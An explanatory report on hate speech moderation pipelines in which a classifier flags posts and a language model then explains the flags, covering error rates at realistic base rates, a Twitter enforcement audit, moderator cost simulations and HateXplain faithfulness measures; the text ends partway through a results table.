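# Hate speech moderation that classifies first and explains afterwards: how it works, and the evidence on transparency, trust and fairness

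## How a flag and an explanation are produced, and what is claimed for them

Hate speech moderation means finding posts that attack people for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms have too many posts to do this by hand. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board (2024), an independent body that rules on appeals against decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

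The usual tool for detecting hate speech is a classifier, a model that scores each post by how likely it is to be hate speech. The score comes without a reason, so many researchers and some companies want to add a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to write one after the classifier flags a post. Supporters of this classify-then-explain pipeline expect it to make moderation more transparent, earn users' trust and treat groups more fairly.

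### One post through the pipeline

Suppose someone writes on a social network: "Refugees are thieves, every last one of them. Lock your doors."

The classifier splits a post into words and pieces of words, converts them to numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1. The score reflects how closely the post resembles those that human annotators labelled hateful in the training data. The software flags any post that scores above a threshold chosen by the platform. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, a post that scores 0.91 is flagged. Depending on the platform, a flagged post may be removed, shown to fewer people or sent to a human moderator.

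The software then builds a prompt for the language model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard structure of a moderation prompt: an instruction, then the policy, then the content. A classify-then-explain pipeline adds the label. In plain words, the prompt reads, "Here is our rule. Here is a post. Our system has marked the post as hate speech. Explain to its author in two sentences why it breaks the rule." The model's explanation might be that the post describes all refugees as criminals, and so attacks people for their immigration status, which the rules forbid. That text goes to the author as a notice, or to a moderator as a note beside the post.

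The language model receives the label but nothing about how the classifier arrived at it. The score may have risen because "refugees" appeared near "thieves", or because of "every last one of them" or "lock your doors". The prompt doesn't include this information, so the language model produces a new argument for the classifier's conclusion. The instruction is also worded as if the flag were correct. That is a problem for this post, because the flag is probably wrong under the current rule of the largest social media company.

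### The rule behind the label

No single definition of hate speech exists for a classifier to learn. The United Nations definition covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explain the Flag* that laws are often narrower and cover only incitement to violence. Platforms write their own rules, which need not match either standard. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank on free expression, judged that Facebook's first public rule caught far more speech than international human rights law requires states to prohibit. In moderation, then, a post counts as hate speech if it breaks the platform's current hate speech rule.

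Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy draws fine distinctions. It bans "direct attacks against people" on the basis of ten characteristics and sorts the attacks into two tiers. Tier 1 holds the more severe ones, such as comparing people to vermin or calling them terrorists or sexual predators. Tier 2 includes insults about character, with "basic criminality" as one example. Refugees and migrants are protected from Tier 1 attacks only, so "Muslims are thieves" and "refugees are rapists" break the rule, but "refugees are thieves" does not. A moderator could still remove that last post by treating "refugees" as a proxy for an ethnic group, which the policy allows. An earlier version of the policy, kept in Meta's public change log, listed "thieves" among the Tier 1 allegations, so the invented post about refugees would then have been a clear violation.

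Even people who know the rule well disagree about how to apply it. In its September 2026 decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board considered a fabricated video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". Meta had read the video as a statement about some refugees and left it up, because its policy exempts attacks on less than half of a group. A majority of the Board read it as an accusation against refugees as a whole and ordered its removal. A minority thought the video targeted the politician's supposed opinions and was not hate speech.

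Severity is also a problem, because a rule can ban statements that people don't find equally serious. Facebook (2018) reported from its own research that people found "boys are gross" less serious than "the trans community is gross", although its rule at the time banned both. Platforms also change their rules. Karg, in *Would it stay up?*, has archived 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules since 2022. A classifier trained on last year's labels can therefore be out of date even if people write the same way as before.

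### Counting the errors

Three rates describe how well a classifier does. Recall is the share of hate speech that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hate speech. A platform can raise recall by lowering the threshold for flagging, but this also produces more false positives.

A classifier's precision depends heavily on how rare its target is. If 0.3% of a million posts are hateful, a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 2,400 posts and wrongly flag 9,970, so only about 19% of the flagged posts would be hateful. The recall and false positive rates are illustrative, but the 0.3% is realistic, as Tonneau and colleagues estimated 0.29% for Twitter.

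| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Harmless | 9,970 | 987,030 | 997,000 |
| Total | 12,370 | 987,630 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 2,400 divided by 12,370, or 19.4%. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a hateful share *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is 0.003, a classifier that flags 80% of hateful posts and 1% of harmless ones flags more harmless posts than hateful ones. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require a false positive rate of about 0.24%. Raising it to 90% would require a rate of roughly 0.027%, or one mistake in every 3,700 harmless posts.

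The same classifier would have a precision of 98.8% on a test set that is half hateful and half harmless. Researchers often build balanced sets like this because a random sample of a few thousand posts would contain almost no hate speech. But precision on such a set predicts very little about precision on a live platform. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the classifier in the table is right about 98.9% of the time, while a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.7% of the time.

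"Harmless" in the table means only that a post does not break the hate speech rule. The 9,970 would include the post about refugees and thieves, and many other unpleasant posts.

If the explainer is instructed to justify every flag, it writes 12,370 justifications, and 9,970 of them are for wrong flags, about four for every one that justifies a correct flag. The text may show no sign of the error, because a capable language model can argue fluently for a wrong label, as it did for the refugee post. The 600 hateful posts that scored below the threshold get no explanation, so a person who reported one of them does not learn from this system why it is still up.

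### What the second stage costs, and what it could do instead

The language model in the example processes about one post in 81. The system uses two stages to limit computing costs. A large model needs far more computing per post than a small classifier, and most posts don't warrant it.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that TikTok has put into practice for video. A first-stage filter that needs little computing compares each new video with a bank of known bad examples and passes only the suspicious ones to a large model. The filter kept 97.5% of traffic away from the large model. By the company's accounting, the whole system needed 1.5% of the computing required to run the large model on every video.

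Unlike an explainer, TikTok's second stage checks the video again and returns a yes or a no, with a probability. Adding it raised the precision of the whole system by 19%, which an explainer that may only justify flags cannot do. Suppose the language model in the worked example were instructed to check each flag, and that it cleared 90% of the wrong ones but also 5% of the right ones. That would leave 2,280 correct flags and 997 wrong ones, raising precision from 19% to about 70%, and the model would still read the same 12,370 posts.

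Saving money may also be becoming a weaker reason to separate the decision from the explanation, since it no longer applies once a platform can afford to run a language model that produces both on every post. Piot and Parapar's *Towards Efficient and Explainable Hate Speech Detection via Model Distillation* (2024) used a language model with 70 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion to produce labels and reasons together. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes Meta and other companies as moving towards using language models for enforcement itself.

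### Which comes first, the label or the reason

Whether the reason can influence the label depends on the order in which the system produces them. *HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which trains small models on reasons from a large one, uses P for the post, C for the class (hateful or not), and R for the reason.

In a classify-then-explain system, one model labels the post, and a second model then writes an explanation based on both the post and the label, so the explanation cannot affect the label. Sarroeira (2024) built such a system in *A Full Hate Speech Detection Pipeline*. RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, labels the post, and then a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini highlights the hateful words as the grounds for the label.

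In explain-then-classify, the model writes R first and then predicts C from both R and P, which Yang and colleagues write as p(C | R, P). *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) illustrates the difference with two prompts. One asks for the single word "hateful" or "non-hateful". The other asks the model to explain its reasoning first, and the researchers take the last word of the answer as the label. The reasoning can then influence the label, but it does not always make it more accurate. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 73.5% on one collection of offensive posts and rose from 73.6% to 74.0% on a collection of implicit hate speech. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and these figures may not hold for current ones. Current models still need the extra computation, because they have to write out their reasoning for every post, including the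 987,630 that nobody would have flagged.

The remaining option is to ask one model for both the label and the explanation in one pass, p([C; R] | P). The order within the answer still matters, because a language model writes from left to right. Piot and Parapar instructed their models to explain why a message is hateful or not "and then tell me your decision", but the same instruction specifies a structured answer in which the verdict field comes before the explanations field. A model that fills in the fields in that order writes its label before any of the explanation, so the result is close to classify-then-explain with a single model in both roles.

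None of these orders guarantees a faithful explanation, one that reports what caused the decision. A plausible explanation, one that people find convincing, is much easier to get, and researchers need separate tests to tell the two apart. Classify-then-explain gives the least reason to expect a faithful explanation, because the model that writes it played no part in the decision.

### Kinds of explanation, and who reads them

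An explanation for flagging the refugee post could be a set of highlighted words, such as "thieves" and "every last one". It could also be free text, like the two-sentence notice above, or a policy citation, such as "Hateful conduct, Tier 2, insults about character". The citation is probably the easiest to check. A moderator who looked up Tier 2 would find that it does not cover refugees, and would overturn the flag.

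The words highlighted to explain a flag can be computed from the classifier itself or chosen by a separate model, and the two kinds of highlighting would look the same on a screen. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) runs a RoBERTa classifier and then computes from it how much each word contributed to the result. One of its methods, Shapley Additive Explanations, averages the effect of including a word over many combinations of the other words. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up how the score changes as the input moves in small steps from a blank text to the real one. Sarroeira's pipeline instead uses a separate model for highlighting, fine-tuned on examples of hate speech with the rationales already marked. That model's 95.9% accuracy is good evidence that it can reproduce such marks, but it doesn't show what influenced RoBERTa's classification.

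The right form of explanation also depends on the reader. Someone whose post is flagged wants to know what to change, or whether an appeal is worthwhile. A moderator wants to confirm or reject the flag quickly. A bystander who sees a labelled post in a feed may want to know what is offensive about it. Piot and Parapar have this reader in mind when they suggest displaying explanations the way X displays Community Notes, which add context beneath a post.

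An auditor reads many explanations, looking for patterns that a user who sees only one could not notice. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four language models the same hateful sentences with only the target group changed, and asked each for a label, a confidence score and a reason. One of the models missed the statement about women in 30 sentence patterns. In 22 of these, it described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but classed the same wording as an attack on a protected group when the target was at least one other group. Wang and Song treat such reasons as the criteria a model states, not as the causes of its verdict. That can be enough for an audit, because a contradiction between two stated criteria is worth knowing about even if neither is the true cause.

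### The three claims and what would support them

Liartis and colleagues observe that users who are given no reason for a removal cannot interpret or contest it, and that the action may look arbitrary or biased. They present explanations as a way to make detection "more transparent, accountable, and informative". Supporting this claim would take more evidence than the fact that users received an explanation. If the explanation names certain words as the cause, changing those words should change the label. People who have read it should be better than others at predicting which posts the system will flag next. Users whose posts were wrongly flagged should win more appeals when they are given a reason than when they are not. An explanation could pass the appeals test and still fail the first test if it cites the rule correctly but misreports what caused the flag.

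Piot and Parapar write that explaining why content is blocked or flagged is "essential for transparency and trust in online platforms". In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also hope for better explanations to users and state that "transparency is essential for trust". But they ask Meta to provide that transparency by publishing the results of its own tests, which is different from explaining a removal to a user and arguably more useful.

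Surveys can measure whether users trust a platform more after reading a reason. Higher trust alone would be weak support for explanations, and could even be a sign of harm. In the worked example, four flags are wrong for every one that is right, so explanations that made people accept every flag more readily would mostly increase acceptance of mistakes. Explanations should raise trust when the flag is right and leave it unchanged, or preferably lower it, when the flag is wrong. An experiment can test this only if participants see wrong flags as well as right ones.

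"Fairness" has two meanings in these claims. Piot and Parapar write that clear rationales help users understand the reasons behind hateful actions, "promoting fairness and reducing misunderstandings", by which they seem to mean that people will feel fairly treated. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) describe a more technical hope among researchers, that if an explanation reveals that a model relied on a word like "Muslim" or "black", someone can spot the biased decision and correct the model. They also cite work that doubts this, partly because explanations may be unfaithful and partly because developers can train a model to hide its reliance on such words.

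This second sense of fairness can be measured. Group fairness compares error rates between groups. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues add up each group's distance from the average. If the false positive rate is 1% for posts about one group and 3% for posts about another, the disparity is 2 percentage points. They do the same for false negatives, the hateful posts that a classifier misses. Individual fairness measures how far the model's output shifts when only the group named in a sentence changes. The fairness claim would be supported if these numbers were lower with explanations than without them in the same system.

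In a classify-then-explain pipeline, the classifier assigns the labels before the language model writes its reasons, so the reasons alone cannot narrow any gap in how the system treats different groups. That requires a user to appeal, a moderator to overrule the flag, or an engineer to retrain the classifier. A study that leaves out this human step can measure how fair people feel the system is, but not whether explanations have made it treat groups more equally.

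## A full day of Twitter: how well the first stage finds hate speech

The worked example used illustrative recall and false positive rates. To measure real ones, people have to read a very large random sample of posts, which is expensive and rarely happens. The audit by Tonneau and colleagues, the source of the 0.29% estimate, is the largest such effort so far. It measured both what Twitter removed and what classifiers could have found.

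### The sample and its labels

The tweets come from the 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022. Other researchers had collected each one about ten minutes after it appeared. Tonneau and colleagues excluded retweets and drew 45,000 tweets in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 45,000 from each of India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, for a total of 540,000. Two thirds of each batch is a random sample. In the remaining third, tweets had a higher chance of selection if they received more engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes) in their first ten minutes.

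Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label counted. Their codebook was based on Twitter's hate speech rule at the time. "Offensive" meant abuse or profanity that targets no protected group, which the rule did not forbid. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels used to score the classifiers are therefore a little uncertain, although the first author rechecked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful.

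The hateful share ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French, or about 225,000 hateful tweets a day across the eight languages. A user who reads 200 tweets a day in order of posting would see one roughly every two days. These numbers depend on the definition of hate speech. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same day, also counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and found a hateful share of 0.7%.

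### What Twitter removed

In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, the team checked which ones still existed. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, 144 (20.4%) were gone. This probably overstates how many Twitter removed. Account suspensions explain 8.6 percentage points, and deletions of single tweets explain the other 11.8. Twitter's data does not show whether the platform or the author deleted those tweets.

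Twitter was much better at removing scams and adult content than hate speech. Compared with similar neutral tweets, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hate speech was 0.2 to 2.8 points more likely to disappear, depending on the statistical controls. Scam accounts are often automated, which makes them easier to catch, but controlling for signs of automation reduced the difference for scams by only about a quarter.

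Violent hate speech got no detectable priority. Twelve of the 60 violent tweets were gone, almost exactly the same share as for the rest. With only 60 violent tweets, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 15 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a modest priority. Wide reach made no difference either, and hateful tweets with more early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

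### A poor classifier can be a useful ranker

Twitter may have removed so little hate speech because its software could not find it. To test this, Tonneau and colleagues ran publicly available detectors on the random samples. They tried up to five popular open-source classifiers per language, all trained on labelled examples, and Google's Perspective API, a commercial service that includes a score for attacks on identity. They also tried GPT-5.1, a language model that OpenAI released long after the tweets. They gave the model a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples, and required it to answer 1 or 0.

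The Perspective API did best in all eight languages, but no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. This may be partly because its prompt told it to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators looked for direct attacks or incitement to violence.

The same scores are more useful for choosing which tweets moderators read than for removing tweets automatically. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. In a batch of 100,000 tweets with 290 hateful ones, the top 3.2% would be 3,200 tweets, about 145 of them hateful. Removing all 3,200 would take down about 3,055 tweets that do not break the rule and still miss about half of the hate speech. A moderator who read those 3,200 would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 when reading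 at random.

Automatic removal needs a score above which nearly every tweet is hateful, while ranking only needs hateful tweets to score higher than most others. That is easier because most tweets look nothing like hate speech. The team measured ranking with average precision, which goes down the list from the highest score and averages the precision at each hateful tweet. A perfect list scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of tweets that are hateful. The Perspective API scored 0.11 for English, which is low but far above the roughly 0.002 that a random list would score. For Turkish it scored only 0.02, about four times the random level.

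### Insults, quotations and missing context

Offensive tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% of scores. A tweet like "Stop spewing rubbish, fool", an example from *HateDay*, doesn't attack anyone for a protected characteristic, but insults and swear words are also common in hate speech. Offensive tweets also far outnumber hateful ones, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese in *HateDay*. A classifier that gives high scores to even a small fraction of them will therefore put many insults at the top of its list.

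Another common error is mistaking quoted hate speech for the writer's own. One high-scoring tweet read, "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?" The tweet contains a hateful word, but the user is asking about someone else's statement.

Some errors come from missing context. The reply "illegal migrants, they say it themselves" could be hateful or not, depending on the tweet it answers. Replies made up 57% of the random language samples, so this situation is common. A better model might not fix these errors if its input is still only the reply.

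### How many moderators it would take

If classifiers are better at sorting than at deciding, people have to make the decisions. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system. It gives each tweet a priority:

priority = hate score × log(1 + engagement)

A tweet with a score of 0.9 and two interactions gets a priority of 0.99. One with a score of 0.3 needs about 26 interactions to reach the same priority. The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from crowding out everything else.

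Moderators start at the top and read until their time runs out. The simulation assumes 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three moderators per tweet, so each moderator adds about 267 fully reviewed tweets a day. It also assumes that moderators recognise all the hate speech they reach and act before it spreads further. The main result is the share of engagement with hateful tweets that moderation would prevent. The researchers used engagement as a proxy for exposure because they had no view counts.

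The team based staffing on the number of moderators per language that the company reported to the EU in 2023, and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. This workforce would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with reported numbers. The reduction was meaningful in English, French and German, but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators would prevent most exposure in German. Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a comparable result, partly because it had more than nine times as many tweets and partly because the classifier ranked them less well.

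Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $400 million a year. With one moderator per tweet instead of three, the cost would fall to 2.6%. Moderating English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, and German alone about $21 million. Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the maximum fines, which are 10% of global turnover under the UK's Online Safety Act and were €50 million under the German law then in force. They conclude that persistent hate speech "reflects resource allocation, not technical limits".

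That conclusion seems too strong. Money would clearly help in English and German, but the total is so high largely because the classifiers rank hate speech poorly in Arabic and Turkish, which is a technical limit. The maximum fine is also a weak test of what a company will pay, since regulators may never impose it. German tweets were already subject to the €50 million fine in 2022, yet Twitter removed hate speech in German no more often than in other languages.

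Using engagement as the measure also makes the task look easier. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, so they get a priority of zero whatever their hate score. The target of an abusive reply may still read it. Getting moderators to see 80% of hateful tweets, instead of preventing 80% of the engagement, would cost 16.6% of revenue. The simulation also uses the same ten-minute count to rank tweets and to calculate how much engagement moderators prevent. A real platform would have that count only after the engagement had happened, so the result applies to real platforms only if early engagement is a good predictor of later engagement.

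### Newer platforms and newer models

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, partway through the five months covered by the removal figures. The researchers attribute most of the enforcement they saw to the old team, which was in place for roughly the first month, so 20.4% is not a reliable estimate of the removal rate on X today. The detection results depend less on who owns the platform, but GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model.

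The nearest recent test on random posts comes from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, read 1,000 random posts from 2025 and judged 27 harmful in some way. Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22%. All six had labels that software applies, mainly to sexual and graphic images. Another 17 were of kinds that Bluesky's staff label by hand, such as intolerance, rudeness and threats, and Bluesky had labelled none of them. With only 17 posts, a system that catches 10% of such posts would still miss them all about one time in six.

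In a separate sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled "intolerant", the researchers agreed with two thirds of the labels. Most of these posts were replies, which the researchers had to judge without seeing the conversation, so they may have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed. Bluesky took a median of 13 days to apply this label. These findings are useful evidence about a working moderation system, but we can infer little from them about what a 2026 language model could do.

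*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) does test a language model on recent Bluesky posts, but it uses an old model, GPT-4o, and only widely shared posts. The model classified 97.7% of 133 posts correctly but found only one of the three hateful ones. Its one false positive was satire that mocked Islamophobic reasoning, another case of confusing a quoted attitude with the author's own.

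In October, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) published *To Jev or Not?*, the best recent comparison of accuracy and cost. They tested structured decision models, which take a text, a question and a fixed set of answers, and return one answer with a score. The comparison included two OpenAI language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, with their reasoning turned off. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

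| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck | Median time per post | Cost per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.655 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.05 s | run locally |
| Decider | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.677 | 0.730 | 0.13 s | run locally |
| Jev | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 | 0.34 s | $0.033 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.974 | 0.84 s | $0.120 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 | 1.43 s | $1.177 |

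Times and costs are for HateCheck, a set of test cases that researchers wrote to probe particular weaknesses. On this set, Jev comes within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol at about 3% of the price. On Dynamic, a set of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, the gap is seven points. Decider beats both OpenAI models on MHS, a collection of social media comments, but does badly on Dynamic. No single column is enough for a platform to choose a model. Adding the right definition of hate speech didn't reliably help. It significantly improved the results in eight of 28 comparisons and significantly worsened them in another eight.

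At these prices, running GPT-6 Sol on 375 million posts a day would cost about $160 million a year, and running Jev would cost about $4.5 million. Even GPT-6 Sol would cost less than half as much as the 21,665 moderators in the simulation. The table can't show how many of the flags would be correct.

Hate speech makes up between 24% and 69% of each of the four collections, far more than on a real platform. In *HateDay*, detectors had a mean average precision of 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this drop comes from the difference in how much hate speech the two sets contain, since 69% of the English HateCheck cases are hateful and even a random ranking would score about 69%. But the 2026 models still confuse offensive posts with hateful ones. On HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hateful when it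 could choose between "hateful", "offensive" and "normal".

With only two labels to choose from, GPT-6 Sol had a recall of 78% and a precision of 64% on HateXplain, which implies a false positive rate of about 20%. If those rates held on Twitter, only about one in 90 flagged tweets would be hateful. The true share is probably much higher, because 41% of HateXplain's non-hateful posts are offensive, and most ordinary tweets are easier to classify than those. Nobody seems to have measured it on a large random sample of tweets.

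### What reaches the second stage

An explainer that must justify every flag has a problem with posts that are offensive but not hateful. To explain why "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is hate speech, it would have to name a protected group that the tweet attacks, and there isn't one. A second stage that could reject flags might reject those where it finds no such group. Paschalides and colleagues tried something similar by asking models separately whether a text targets people for their identity and whether it is abusive. One small model had labelled nearly every MHS comment as hateful, and the separate questions corrected 1,255 of its false positives. In 96% of these, the model found abuse but no attack on identity.

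Splitting the question is risky because one wrong answer can clear a hateful post. It lowered Decider's recall on HateCheck from 76% to 17%. Across all 40 comparisons, it significantly improved the results six times and worsened them 14 times, and it never significantly improved the results of either OpenAI model.

Sending uncertain posts to a stronger model worked better. When the 20% of posts that Laya classified with the least confidence went to GPT-6 Sol, macro-F1 on Dynamic rose from 0.658 to 0.729. Sending the same share to GPT-5.6 Luna lowered the score on HateXplain, so the second model has to be better than Laya at the kind of post it receives.

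Explanations could also help the moderators who read a ranked list. A moderator who reviews 100 tweets an hour has 36 seconds for each. If a note beside each tweet let moderators review 150 an hour without making more mistakes, the cost of preventing 80% of exposure would fall from 7.9% to 5.3% of revenue. A note that takes longer to read than the tweet could easily slow them down and raise the cost.

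The second stage receives only the posts that the first stage flags, so it can't correct the ones the first stage misses. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur or swear word. One of the three language models tested on it, the one with few false alarms, failed to flag it. If that model were the first stage, its flags might look reliable and their explanations might be good, while posts like this stayed up without review.

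To estimate how much hate speech its classifier misses, a platform must also check posts that the classifier did not flag. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that does this every day. A machine learning model helps choose a probability sample, in which every post has a known chance of selection, and a language model labels the chosen posts. The language model can make the same mistakes as the classifier, so people still need to check some of its labels.

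## HateXplain: testing whether a classifier's reasons are its real reasons

A moderator who sees "vermin" highlighted in a flagged post will probably assume the word caused the flag. Researchers can test that assumption by deleting the word and running the classifier again. Many such tests on hate speech use the dataset from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020).

### What the annotators marked

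The dataset contains 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a loosely moderated social network. Mathew and colleagues found them by searching for words from lists of hateful and abusive terms. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. By majority vote, 5,935 posts were hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal. For the other 919, all three workers chose different labels. Ten target groups appear often enough to analyse, including Muslims, Jews, women, gay people and refugees.

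Two or three workers then highlighted the words that justified each "hate speech" or "offensive" label. These rationales average 5.5 words in posts that average 23. Some of the workers had not chosen the label themselves, so their rationales justify another person's decision.

The search method makes the task easier than it would be on ordinary posts. Three words, two of them slurs, appear in 30% of the hateful posts, and a slur is easy to highlight.

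### Getting reasons out of a classifier

Suppose a classifier gives the post "Migrants are vermin" a score of 0.90. Different methods for finding which words produced that score can give different answers.

The method that takes the least computation is to read the classifier's attention weights. BERT, the language model behind most of these studies, processes each word by mixing in information from the others, and attention weights set the proportions. BERT's label comes from a summary token at the start of the text, so researchers look at how much weight that token gives to each word. It might give 0.30 to "migrants", 0.20 to "are" and 0.50 to "vermin". The standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights in each, so reading one set leaves out the other 143 and everything else the network does to the information.

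Attribution methods look at the score instead. The average effect that Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) assigns to a word *t* is:

φₜ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{t} of [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {t}) − f(S) ]

Here *N* is the set of words in the post, *S* is a selection without *t*, and *f*(*S*) is the score when the classifier is given only *S*. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the words could be added. Suppose a blank text scores 0.05, "migrants" alone 0.20, "vermin" alone 0.40 and the two together 0.90, while "are" never changes the score. Adding "vermin" raises the score by 0.35 from blank and by 0.70 when "migrants" is already there, so its value is the average, 0.525. "Migrants" gets the average of 0.15 and 0.50, which is 0.325, and "are" gets 0. The values add up to 0.85, the difference between the full post and the blank one. A 23-word post has more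 than eight million selections, so software estimates the values from a sample. LIME, a related method, runs the classifier on many copies of the post with random words missing and fits a weighted sum to the scores.

Integrated Gradients uses the slope of the score *F* along the path from the blank input *x′* to the real input *x*:

IGₜ = (xₜ − x′ₜ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xₜ dα

An example score is 0.05 + 0.15*m* + 0.35*v* + 0.35*mv*², where *m* and *v* rise from 0 to 1 as "migrants" and "vermin" fade in. This formula gives the same four scores as before when each word is fully present or absent. Along the path, where *m* and *v* both equal α, the slope for "migrants" is 0.15 + 0.35α², which averages 0.27, and the slope for "vermin" is 0.35 + 0.70α², which averages 0.58. SHAP gave about 0.33 and 0.53. Both calculations are valid, but Integrated Gradients also depends on how the network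 treats partly present words, which cannot occur in a real post.

### Plausible or faithful

The standard measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight words as reasons. Plausibility compares the highlighted words *M* with the human rationale *H*:

IoU (intersection over union) = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

token F1 = 2|M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

Faithfulness compares the probability *p* that the classifier gives its chosen label before and after a change to the post *x*:

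comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without M)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(M alone)

High comprehensiveness means the label depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the original probability.

In an invented example, a classifier labels the post "Those migrants are vermin and should all be driven out" as hate speech with a probability of 0.92. Annotators mark the words "migrants", "vermin", "driven" and "out". Two methods give different reasons for the classifier's label.

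| | Highlighting A | Highlighting B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | migrants, are, vermin, driven | those, migrants, should, all |
| IoU | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Token F1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Probability without these words | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Probability from these words alone | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Sufficiency | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Most moderators would prefer A, but B is much closer to what the classifier did. The classifier seems to react to the pattern "those … should all", so it might also flag "Those migrants should all get a vote". An engineer would want to know that, and couldn't learn it from A.

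Both kinds of measure have weaknesses. People disagree about which words matter. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the average IoU between HateXplain's annotators at 0.35. Deleting words also leaves odd text, which may itself lower a classifier's confidence. A comparison with deleting five random words would help to separate this effect from the effect of losing the words the classifier relied on, but the main HateXplain results don't include one.

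### Accurate classifiers with poor explanations

Mathew and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without the human rationales. For the rationale-trained versions, they averaged the workers' highlights into a target set of attention weights and penalised the classifier for departing from it:

total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss

A larger λ puts more pressure on the classifier to attend to the words people marked. The table compares BERT with BiRNN, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. IoU F1 counts the classifier's highlighting as a match only if its overlap with the human highlighting exceeds 0.5.

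| Classifier | Reasons from | Accuracy | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | attention | 62.1% | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN, rationale-trained | attention | 62.9% | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | attention | 69.0% | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, rationale-trained | attention | 69.8% | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
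| BERT | LIME | 69.0% | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, rationale-trained | LIME | 69.8% | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

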